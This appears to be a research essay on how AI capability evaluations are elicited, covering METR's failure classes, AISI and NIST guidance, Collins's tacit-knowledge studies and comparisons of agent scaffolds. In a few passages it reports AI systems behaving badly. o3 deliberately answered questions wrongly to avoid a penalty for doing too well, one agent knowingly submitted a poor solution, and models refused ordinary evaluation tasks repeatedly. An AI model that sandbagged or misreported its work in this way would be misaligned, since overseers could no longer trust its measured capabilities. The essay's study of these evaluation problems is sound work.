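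METR counts failures caused by bugs as spurious. But if a browsing tool garbles a website and the repair is extra code for that one site, METR treats the failure as a trade-off, even though it looks like a bug. This is because an evaluator could keep adding such code until the tool suited the tuning tasks and little else.

METR also gives tests for recognising spurious failures that come from a model's habits. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot and correct these failures without knowing the subject. The failures should also recur, mostly in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that training or a prompt could correct, whereas one that errs in both directions may be bad at judging difficulty. If these tests work, a careful junior evaluator could use them to do a good part of the work of separating spurious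 failures from real ones.

The stopping rule has two parts. The evaluator must have fixed or patched every spurious failure on the tuning set. They must also have addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five biggest causes. The evaluator then runs the evaluation set, and METR asks them to read every run there that fell short of the best score and write down why it did.

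 The written reasons let an outsider check the sorting afterwards.

The rule limits the evaluator's effort but doesn't establish that the elicitation gap has closed, because new failures may still be appearing when the work stops. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team would test that claim. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a reference model first. In its overview of these resources, it hoped that a small team already set up and experienced in such evaluations could complete the elicitation within a month, but it gave no estimate for beginners.

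### How well tested is the classification?

METR released the material as version 0.1 and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested experimentally whether the three classes are natural groups that behave as expected.

METR partly tested this in its later GPT-4o report. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs. In 18 runs, for example, the model submitted an answer before it had enough information, even though it had many tokens left. By this count, about half of the failures had a plausible general fix.

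METR then tested one such fix on ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to the faulty step, sampled new actions until one was free of the fault, and let the model continue. Four of the ten runs succeeded. In three of the other six, removing the first failure exposed another, and the model repeated much the same action until it ran out of tokens.

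If four in ten of all 78 spurious failures were recoverable, about 31 of the 152 failed runs would become successes. That estimate is weak because it relies on only ten runs, which METR chose for a fault that looked easy to patch. Rewinding a run also gives it a second chance, which would rescue some runs without any repair. The trial does suggest that failures labeled "spurious" are probably fixable, but that many of those runs would still fail after the first fix.

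Later work uses the idea without testing it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* mentions spurious failures as one possible way to define a problem worth recording. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, instead sort underestimates by cause: deliberate underperformance, obstacles in the environment, grading faults and refusals. Neither paper shows whether two evaluators would put the same failure in the same METR class. An organisation would want to know that before giving junior staff the job of classifying failures.

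### A worked example

Suppose a default run solves 20 of 50 tasks, or 40%. An evaluator reads the 30 failures and classifies 9 as spurious, 6 as trade-offs and 15 as real. The score then depends on how the evaluator treats these failures.

| Treatment | Tasks counted as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every failure as it is | 20 | 40% |
| Fix the 9 spurious failures and rerun them; 6 succeed | 26 | 52% |
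| Count all 9 spurious failures as successes | 29 | 58% |
| Count all 9, and also recover all 6 trade-offs | 35 | 70% |

To raise the score from 40% to 52%, an evaluator needs the skill to notice that nine failures have a general fix, and then to make the fix work. An evaluator who looks only at the score gains none of those 12 points. One who reads the transcripts but mistakes four of the nine for real failures would rerun the other five, recover about three, and report about 46%.

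The next 6 points depend on whether repaired runs would succeed. Three of the nine failed again after the repair, perhaps because the model then reached a step it could not do. METR's guidelines allow the evaluator to count them as successes anyway, which saves labour, but the reruns are better evidence. At the recovery rate from METR's GPT-4o trial, nine reruns would yield three or four successes and a score of about 47%.

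Whether the final 12 points should count depends partly on whose use of the model the evaluation is meant to represent. A determined attacker could adapt an agent to each kind of task, but a single general agent would probably still lose some points to trade-offs between them. The 70% figure also assumes that every adaptation succeeds.

METR's guidelines permit any of the three higher scores if the evaluator handles each type of failure consistently. Those scores span 18 points, while the standard error with only 50 tasks is about 7 points. A reader who sees "58% after elicitation" therefore needs to know how the evaluator counted failures.

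Sorting errors can raise the score as well as lower it. Each real failure that an evaluator wrongly calls spurious and counts as a success adds 2 points. Rerunning only the failures can also raise the score by luck. If the model would solve 30% of the nine tasks on a second attempt without any repair, then nearly three of the six recovered tasks would have been solved without the evaluator's work. Rerunning all 50 tasks with the repaired setup removes this bias, because tasks that the model first solved by luck can now fail. A full rerun is a natural check for spurious failures, since their fixes should by definition suit nearly every task.

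METR's guidelines also tend to raise capability estimates. Evaluators may correct for failures fairly freely, but METR wants them to alter and rerun a task because of a suspicious success only if the code has a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. METR set the stricter rule for successes because a developer could otherwise hide a dangerous ability by calling inconvenient successes spurious.

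### Judgements that a novice is likely to miss

Experienced evaluators have described several cases where reading transcripts changed their view of a score. None of these accounts compares experienced evaluators with beginners, so any claim about what a beginner would have missed is an inference.

A skilled evaluator has some idea of what a model ought to score, so a score that seems too low gives them a reason to read the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues did this with Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, because the model had done unexpectedly badly. They found that the agent sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" caught only some of the refusals, because models refuse in many ways, so the team turned to more sophisticated automated scanning.

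Some of the signs that make a skilled evaluator suspicious of a result can be written down as a checklist. METR lists failure on relatively easy tasks and wildly uneven results on repeated attempts at one task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. Another sign is a new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at following instructions or using tools. These signs are easy to check if somebody has already estimated how hard the tasks are and kept the older models' results.

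Even teams that know a benchmark well can publish or record a score that is too low. The researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, their benchmark for reproducing scientific findings. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist outside the team, then told them that a scaffold using Claude Code did drastically better than their own, especially after he had fixed a few grading errors. They spent three days validating this and then declared the benchmark solved. Kirgis and colleagues attribute a 17% underestimate of Opus 4.5 to overly strict grading on this benchmark, and report a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a scoring bug in a METR task suite.

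A skilled evaluator also judges whether the model lacks an ability or has a bad tool. When METR tested a ready-made ReAct agent with GPT-4, it performed very poorly until METR's engineers added an output limit and a timeout to its command tools. Without these, one large file can fill the context or one hanging command can use up the run, and the transcript may then look as if the model forgot or stalled. Even with both fixes, the agent did noticeably worse than METR's own simple agent on the same model. Inspect now limits tool output by default, so at least one of the fixes no longer depends on an expert remembering it.

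A model's explanation of a failure can be misleading. In one of AISI's transcripts, a model said it had to give up because it had no access to the program files it needed. An evaluator can't tell from this message whether a file was missing, the model had overlooked it, or the puzzle was meant to be solved without it, and has to look in the sandbox to find out. In a case cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 gave wrong answers to physics questions that would have looked like ignorance without its reasoning, which showed that it expected a penalty for doing too well and decided to answer wrongly on purpose.

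Error messages are only a rough guide to whether a faulty tool caused a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and other work in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. But an agent can recover from a rejected command, as happened in the office tasks, while in one of METR's GPT-4o runs a stray block of blank space inside a tool call ended the attempt. An error count doesn't distinguish between these cases. Repairing the tool and rerunning the task to see whether the result changes is a stronger test.

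The fault may also lie in the task. τ-Bench Airline tests customer-service agents on conversations with a simulated customer. One strict measure credits an agent only when it succeeds on all five attempts at a task, so a single faulty conversation can fail the task. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered scores on this measure by nearly 50%.

The third judgement requires knowing a particular model's habits. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes nine anonymised models that failed in distinct ways. One kept switching between approaches, another insisted that it had tried everything, and a third repeated the same tool calls. Two became wordy and incoherent and needed frequent prompting to continue. A single change to the standard prompt is unlikely to help all of them.

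The most damaging behaviour came from the model labelled B4, which refused repeatedly in about 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting the refusal through the answer tool. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusal transcripts ran to about 800 messages each, so an evaluator who saw only their length could have mistaken them for sustained work on the task. The AISI researchers thought B4 might have solved many more tasks without the refusals, but they did not test this.

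They also found that a setting can be on but have little effect. They set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but one developer's models barely used it. A junior evaluator who checked the configuration file would have found nothing wrong.

A model's habits can also distort comparisons between models. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's write-up of a talk, Marius Buleandra of Anthropic saw a new model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Before reporting the gain, he read the transcripts. The new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. At least part of the gain therefore came from avoiding the defect, and the older model's score was probably too low. Reading only the new model's failures would not have revealed this.

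What an evaluator knows about models' habits goes out of date quickly. In AISI's sample, several older models drifted into asking for help or declaring the task impossible, but the newest model from each of the two developers hardly ever did. One of the new models had a different problem: 31% of its transcripts contained a usage-policy warning. An evaluator who had learned to get the older models to continue would have needed to read the new transcripts to discover those warnings.

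## How much of this skill can be written down?

Much of what these evaluators knew can be written as one-sentence rules once somebody has noticed it, such as "cap the length of tool output" or "be suspicious when a new model does worse than the old one." Published guidance now contains many such rules and is strongest on experimental method and record-keeping. It has much less on how to design a scaffold for a particular model or work out why a run failed. A better manual would bring junior evaluators closer to the experts if this gap exists because nobody has had time to fill it, but not if the missing knowledge can't be written down.

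The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists pass such knowledge between laboratories.

### Collins's study of the TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. Earlier gas lasers worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the current tends to arc through the gas instead of exciting it evenly. The Canadian design prevented arcing by sending very short pulses of current across the laser rather than along it. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version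 could build another in a few days.

Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed the scientists there, and later those at the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique. Much had already been published on the laser, but nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Interviewees also described two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

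Secrecy was part of the problem. Scientists who saw other laboratories as competitors would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, and visitors often did not know what to ask. But even open builders could leave out something important, because they did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working only from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, making the connecting wire too long for the laser to work, whereas someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold it close to the top electrode.

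Instructions could also be too strict. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One laboratory tried to follow this and could not overcome the difficulties. Two others built working lasers with cruder electrodes, one by filing them roughly to shape using templates and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

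Collins warns that this field is not typical of science and probably suits his argument especially well, since the laser was new and few of the scientists had learned the relevant habits in their training. He also allows that someone might succeed from publications alone. When he wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. The laboratory began by phoning the article's authors, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

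Evaluators have an advantage over laser builders because they can copy software exactly. A junior evaluator who downloads an expert's scaffold also gets the features that the expert never thought to mention. Even with lasers, a finished product could replace some of the skill. One British laboratory bought a commercial model after its own attempt failed.

On the other hand, a laser builder could see whether the laser worked. A badly elicited model still produces a score, and the score doesn't show that the elicitation was poor. An evaluator who gets a plausible 40% may see no reason to ask anyone for help.

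### Which kind of tacit knowledge is it?

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the person who needs it hasn't received it. The people who have it may be keeping it secret, may not realise that others lack it, or may not have noticed it themselves.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to a person's body and brain and comes with practice. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and an explanation would not keep a beginner upright.
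- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. An example is knowing how close to stand to a stranger, which depends on the country and the occasion.

Knowledge of the capacitor's wire length looks relational, since one sentence would have solved the problem. Yet Taber (2013), in a review of the book, reports that laboratories sometimes can't transfer craft knowledge without exchanging staff, and that Collins treats such knowledge as collective. These views are compatible because anyone can add a detail to a manual once they know it matters, but a sense of which details matter may come only from working with people who have built the device.

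Most of the documented examples of elicitation skill are relational, meaning that they can be written down. METR described the fixes its engineers made to GPT-4's command tools, for example, and any reader can now copy them. Some knowledge may stay unstated for security reasons. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises 2025 discussions between members of the International Network and the AI industry. They left open the question of how much evaluators should reveal about their methods, because openness can make it easier for others to reproduce a dangerous capability.

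Unlike cycling, elicitation depends little on physical skill. The closest equivalent is probably the pattern recognition that comes from reading many transcripts. An evaluator who sees a model repeating the same steps may suspect a faulty tool before blaming the model. Experts can often give a reason afterwards, but that reason might not have led a beginner to the same suspicion.

Other parts of the skill look collective. Evaluators have to judge how much work counts as a good-faith attempt to improve an agent, and when a hint in the prompt starts to give away the answer. No measurement settles these questions. An evaluator presumably learns what colleagues accept by seeing which choices they challenge.

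So far, we can only infer how elicitation skill divides among the three kinds. Collins could trace who had learned from whom, but much of the evidence about elicitation comes from experts describing their own cases. These descriptions include only what the experts could put into words, so they probably make the skill look easier to write down than it is.

### The UK AI Security Institute's checklist

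The UK AI Security Institute has tried to put elicitation skill in writing. Its Science of Evaluations Team spent two months standardising how the Institute's research groups run elicitation experiments, and produced a checklist.

The first aim is scientific rigour. Evaluators establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also prevent data leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the tuning, and allow for differences between the tuning tasks and the test tasks. The second aim is to share knowledge inside the Institute. Researchers report results in a consistent format and include failed experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. Reports of failures could be especially useful to newcomers, because published papers mostly describe techniques that worked.

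The third aim, which the Institute calls "elicitation craftsmanship", concerns prompts and scaffolds. Evaluators should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model has appropriate tools, and try every prompting technique that could improve its performance, such as having it reason step by step.

The Institute treats some elements, particularly the more intuitive or creative ones, as "evolving norms" that it expects its community of practice to shape. Its description of the protocol doesn't classify every item, but the first two aims consist almost entirely of rules, so the norms probably fall mainly under craftsmanship.

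Even within craftsmanship, every item can be phrased as an instruction, so the wording is a poor guide to how much skill an item needs. A better test is whether a beginner could tell that they had carried it out. Anyone can tell whether they ran a pilot study, but a junior evaluator could try two prompts and believe they had exhausted the useful prompting techniques, because judging that requires knowing what the techniques are, which of them suit the model, and when another attempt is unlikely to help.

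"Egregious" causes the same difficulty. METR's classes of failure make the term more precise, but someone still has to do the sorting.

Collins makes a similar point about algebra. A teacher can explain in a week that a term changes sign when it moves to the other side of an equation. The pupil also has to know when two x's mean the same thing, and no list of examples would cover every case. Any checklist relies on its readers to fill such gaps, perhaps more than its writers realise.

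### The Network's guide for new evaluators

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document for evaluators outside government and the AI companies. It covers existing automated evaluations, which the Network expects to be among the first that new evaluators run. It is the closest of the official documents to a manual for junior evaluators.

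Its most specific rule concerns how to divide the tasks. The Network recommends three sets with no tasks in common, a scheme for which it refers readers to the UK Institute's protocol:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves;
- a tuning set of about 70–80% of the tasks;
- an evaluation set of about 20–30%.

A benchmark of 100 tasks might be split into 4, 72 and 24, with only the last 24 counting toward the final score. If the model solves about half of them, the standard error is roughly 10 percentage points. Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, might be split into 3, 28 and 9, which gives a standard error of about 17 points. A 10-point improvement from better elicitation would be too small to distinguish from that noise. Running each puzzle several times reduces the noise from individual runs, but not from the choice of which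 nine puzzles are in the evaluation set.

The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set typically matters more. With 1,000 tasks, an evaluator could tune on 100 and keep nearly 900 for the final score, reducing the standard error to under 2 points. With 40, any split leaves too few tasks either for tuning or for the final score. The best split depends on how much the evaluator expects tuning to help, which a beginner has little basis for estimating.

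Similar tasks can also make the evaluation set an unfair test of the tuned prompt. This happens, for example, when two puzzles rely on the same trick and one is in the tuning set and the other in the evaluation set. Someone has to know the tasks well to notice this, but the person tuning the prompt is not supposed to look at the evaluation set, so it makes sense for a colleague to split the tasks. The Network asks evaluators to record why they split the tasks as they did, which would at least let a reviewer check.

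For the model's settings, the Network mostly tells evaluators to record their choices. They should document and justify the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are), report the reasoning effort, name the provider that served the model, and say whether safeguards were on. The Network does advise them to match reasoning effort to the evaluation's purpose, and notes that higher effort generally improves performance. These records help an experienced reviewer find a bad setting later, but are much less useful if no such reviewer reads the report.

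One of the Network's checks turns an expert's suspicion of a low score into a procedure. The Network tells evaluators to compare results on the exploratory set with the developer's own scores or other published results, and to investigate large discrepancies.

With so few tasks, this check catches only gross faults. Suppose the developer reports 80% and the evaluator tries five typical tasks. If the model fails all five, something is almost certainly wrong, because that would happen only about 3 times in 10,000 with a correct setup. But even with a correct setup, the model would solve three or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the evaluator can conclude little from three successes. The check also needs a published score for comparison, which a private benchmark may not have.

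### Where the guidance stops

The Network's document formally excludes agentic evaluations, which raise further issues such as scaffold design and sandbox configuration. It refers readers to other documents for these, including METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2, a US government draft. This is a large omission, because Starace's results suggest that the choice of scaffold and tools can change an agent's score considerably. A junior evaluator therefore gets the most detailed help with question-and-answer tests, which involve fewer elicitation choices.

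The Network also leaves open which practices evaluators should put first when money or staff are short. Its members had already raised this question in their 2025 discussions, both for evaluation in general and for elicitation in particular. Knowing what to skip is part of the skill. An expert with two days might skip the temperature setting and go straight to the failed transcripts, while a beginner has a long list of sensible practices with no order of importance.

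### NIST AI 800-2

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's later document still links to that draft. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and says consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge". It also says automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organisations are also the most likely to give the work to junior staff.

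The draft follows the order of an evaluation, from setting objectives and choosing benchmarks to running the tests and reporting the results. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton researchers, describes Practice 1.1 as defining clear objectives and Practice 1.2 as choosing benchmarks that meet them. A beginner can easily tell whether they have written down an objective, but needs more experience to tell whether a benchmark meets it.

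NIST asked commenters which practices in its draft were established and which were still emerging, so a junior evaluator reading the draft cannot assume that all of them are equally well established.

The Network takes three design principles from NIST: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. These can conflict. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a French-language report on the draft, gives the example of a 500,000 weighted-token limit on an agent's input and output. A fixed limit stops one model from beating another simply by using more computing power. But models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. Weighted tokens don't convert directly into plain ones, but a limit chosen for fair comparison may still be much too low to show what a model can do. The evaluator has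 to know whether the evaluation is meant to compare models or to find out what a model can do.

The NIST centre responsible for the draft has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on more draft guidance, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it.

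Other researchers are seeking consensus among experts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that is being used in a Delphi study, in which experts typically give their views over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. This could separate widely accepted rules from one laboratory's habits. But a Delphi study can collect only what experts are able to say. Collins made much the same objection to questionnaires about scientific knowledge, because scientists are often unaware of what they have learned or whom they learned it from.

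### Defaults, questions and judgement

Most elicitation decisions have one part that software can handle, one that a checklist can prompt someone to examine, and one that needs judgement. The division below is inferred from the published guidance and the earlier cases. Nobody has tested it on junior evaluators.

| Decision | Possible default | Possible checklist question | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
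| Dividing the tasks | A random split, with the evaluation set locked | Did anyone look at the evaluation set during tuning? | How to split a small benchmark, and which tasks are too alike |
| Token budget | A generous limit and an automatic measure of remaining growth | Was the score still rising at the limit? | Whether a higher score would matter enough to pay for it |
| Reasoning effort | A high setting when measuring best performance | Did the model actually reason more? | What to try if it did not |
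| Refusals | Automatic retries and a transcript scanner | In what share of runs did the model refuse? | Whether a reworded prompt still tests the same ability |
| Tools | A shell, a time limit and capped output | Did tool errors or missing tools affect failed runs? | Whether the tool or the model caused the failure |
| Scaffold | One general-purpose agent | Has someone tried a second scaffold on the tuning set? | What to change for this model and these tasks |

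A default can replace much of an evaluator's judgment. Once a framework automatically measures how much scores are still rising at the token limit, a junior evaluator no longer needs to suspect that the budget is too small. The checklist questions are useful only if the evaluator can answer them. Counting refusals is easy with a reliable scanner, but deciding whether a tool error affected the outcome is harder.

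The last column still contains most of the diagnosis, along with decisions about what the evaluation is for, such as whether more accuracy is worth the money. These decisions need authority as well as skill, and a junior evaluator can reasonably pass them to whoever commissioned the test.

### Why is the rest unwritten?

One explanation is that experts have been too busy to write it down. The UK Institute needed only two months to standardise its practices, which suggests that much of the knowledge could already be put into words. NIST also describes a paper that turns evaluators' experience from different transcript-analysis projects into steps with concrete examples. Li and colleagues' ten rules for office tasks go further, because they can be put into a prompt without interpretation.

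The laser study only partly supports this explanation. Collins saw the literature improve. Early articles mainly claimed priority, while a later one listed part numbers. But laboratories that licensed their designs to manufacturers kept advising them as well as supplying the engineers' drawings. More detailed documentation may have reduced the need for contact without removing it.

The other explanation is that the knowledge changes with each model, too fast to be written down. The short-lived model habits in the UK Institute's transcript study fit this. Official guidance is badly suited to recording such habits, since NIST's comment period alone lasted 60 days. The Network's guide describes practices meant to hold across models and contains no advice on any particular model's habits.

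This second explanation, that the knowledge changes fast, is easy to confuse with the claim that it is tacit, but fast-changing knowledge can still be written down. A team could put "This model often refuses by submitting an apology as its answer" in a shared file and delete it when it stops being true. The note may be useless in six months, which is a reason to write shorter notes more often.

However, the first person to test a new model has no notes on it and has to discover its habits directly. METR has largely written down the procedure for this. Choosing a good hypothesis about a failure is harder to specify, and practice is most likely to matter there.

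An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Junior evaluators would receive the best available notes and try to elicit capabilities from two models, one that the notes cover and one released after the notes were written. Experts would do the same. If better notes closed the gap between juniors and experts on both models, the missing knowledge could be written down but mostly hadn't been. If the gap closed only on the first model, the notes had captured facts about that model but not the ability to find such facts.

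The existing evidence suggests that the answer depends on the part of the work. Separate tuning and evaluation sets, output limits and token budget checks remain useful from one model to the next, so any gaps in the published guidance on them will probably close with time. Prompts that correct a model's habits go out of date much faster, so published guidance on those will probably always lag behind current models.

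## Do general default scaffolds already match specially tuned ones?

Junior evaluators would benefit greatly from not having to design scaffolds, since published guidance covers that skill least. On software tasks, they may not have to. Several comparisons from 2026 found that a good general scaffold scores about as well as a commercial one that its maker tuned to the model. There are exceptions, some of them large, and evaluators who run only the default scaffold will see little sign of them.

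### METR's comparison

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics have argued that coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex must do much better, given how much work has gone into them. In February 2026 a METR researcher tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR already had results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

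Triframe does more work per step than ReAct. Before each action, one instance of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals so that Triframe takes only the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file-editing tool, while Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan. Both have far more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

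Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample is a simulated repeat of the evaluation, built from the real results. METR usually draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then runs of each task. The same item can be drawn more than once, so a sample may repeat some tasks and leave out others. Thousands of these samples give an idea of how much the result depends on the particular tasks and runs in the data.

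A figure of 50.7% is close to an even split. The 14.5% favors Triframe, but by the usual standard the difference would be significant only if one scaffold won about 97.5% of the samples.

A moderate difference could still have gone unnoticed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, model the chance of success on a task as

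p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%, which makes β roughly 1. With that slope, a scaffold that raised success from 50% to 60% on tasks at the horizon would make the horizon about one and a half times as long. METR's January 2026 estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both scaffolds, so a comparison between scaffolds is more precise than the interval suggests. It might still miss a ten-point effect.

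### The work behind METR's defaults

METR's researcher did much of what a skilled evaluator does after a default run. Both products received two small additions: messages stating how many tokens remained, and retries for requests that timed out. The researcher then read the transcripts of tasks where a product had done far worse than METR's own scaffold. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored those runs. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the ones it flagged.

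Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

These checks mostly favoured the products, which makes their failure to do better more convincing. But METR didn't tune the products to its tasks. Their makers built them for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR's researcher thinks minor changes, such as a prompt against giving up early, could make the products moderately better. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much an expert could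 gain by tuning a scaffold to these tasks.

The choice of default also mattered. In METR's preliminary data, Opus 4.5 appears to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with the default that probably suited its model better. An organisation that had only ReAct might have found that GPT-5 did better with Codex. METR had both because its staff had built Triframe earlier, originally for OpenAI's o1-preview.

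In METR's earlier setups, Kwa and colleagues put the most work into OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about two to three engineer-weeks of iterative development for each. Other models used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. They say that proper elicitation can make a very large difference and call their results "a reasonable lower bound". Even after that work, o1 abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of the 32 failed runs that METR examined, submitting either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. METR's guidelines would class some of these as spurious failures, so better elicitation would probably have improved o1's results.

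When METR moved from Vivaria, its in-house harness, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that those models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect. The other three models, all from Anthropic, showed no significant difference in scores. When METR compared GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet again on its newer set of tasks, their time horizons were nearly the same under both harnesses.

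So METR's default scaffolds were good, and people who knew the models had built and checked them. A weaker default can do much worse. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 performed drastically better with Claude Code than with the benchmark's own scaffold.

### Does changing the scaffold matter more than running it again?

A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared this variation with the effects of changing the scaffold and changing the model. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, in the open-source product OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They also repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating a run. Changing the model altered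 the outcome of 26%.

Four of the models also ran on a larger set of easier tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each one solved, averaged over any repeat runs and rounded.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 93% | 93% |

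Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from about −1 to +1. A very simple scaffold therefore performed about as well as an elaborate commercial one, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Repeat runs also guard against false alarms. In DeepSeek's second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was significant in that run alone but not over both runs.

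The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably, based on the transcripts, because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When Claude Code's limit cut a reply off, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 attempts ended at its limit, 33 of them in failure. On the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher limit, though that increase could be chance. An evaluator who ran this model only in OpenCode would have reported too low a score because of one setting.

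OpenCode is not always a bad scaffold. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, though the figure is imprecise because there were so few tasks.

Contamination may have narrowed the gaps on SWE-bench Verified here too. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. They couldn't remove what the models had learned in training. But they also found no consistent leader on spreadsheet editing or data analysis with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

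Other studies find a similar mix of small differences and large exceptions. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran a range of models in seven scaffolds. On general tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models but 39.2 points for a Qwen model. Part of each gap is probably chance, since the best and worst of seven scores would differ somewhat even if the scaffolds were equally good. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna all scored about two points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's own Codex, so a provider's own scaffold is apparently not always the best one for its models.

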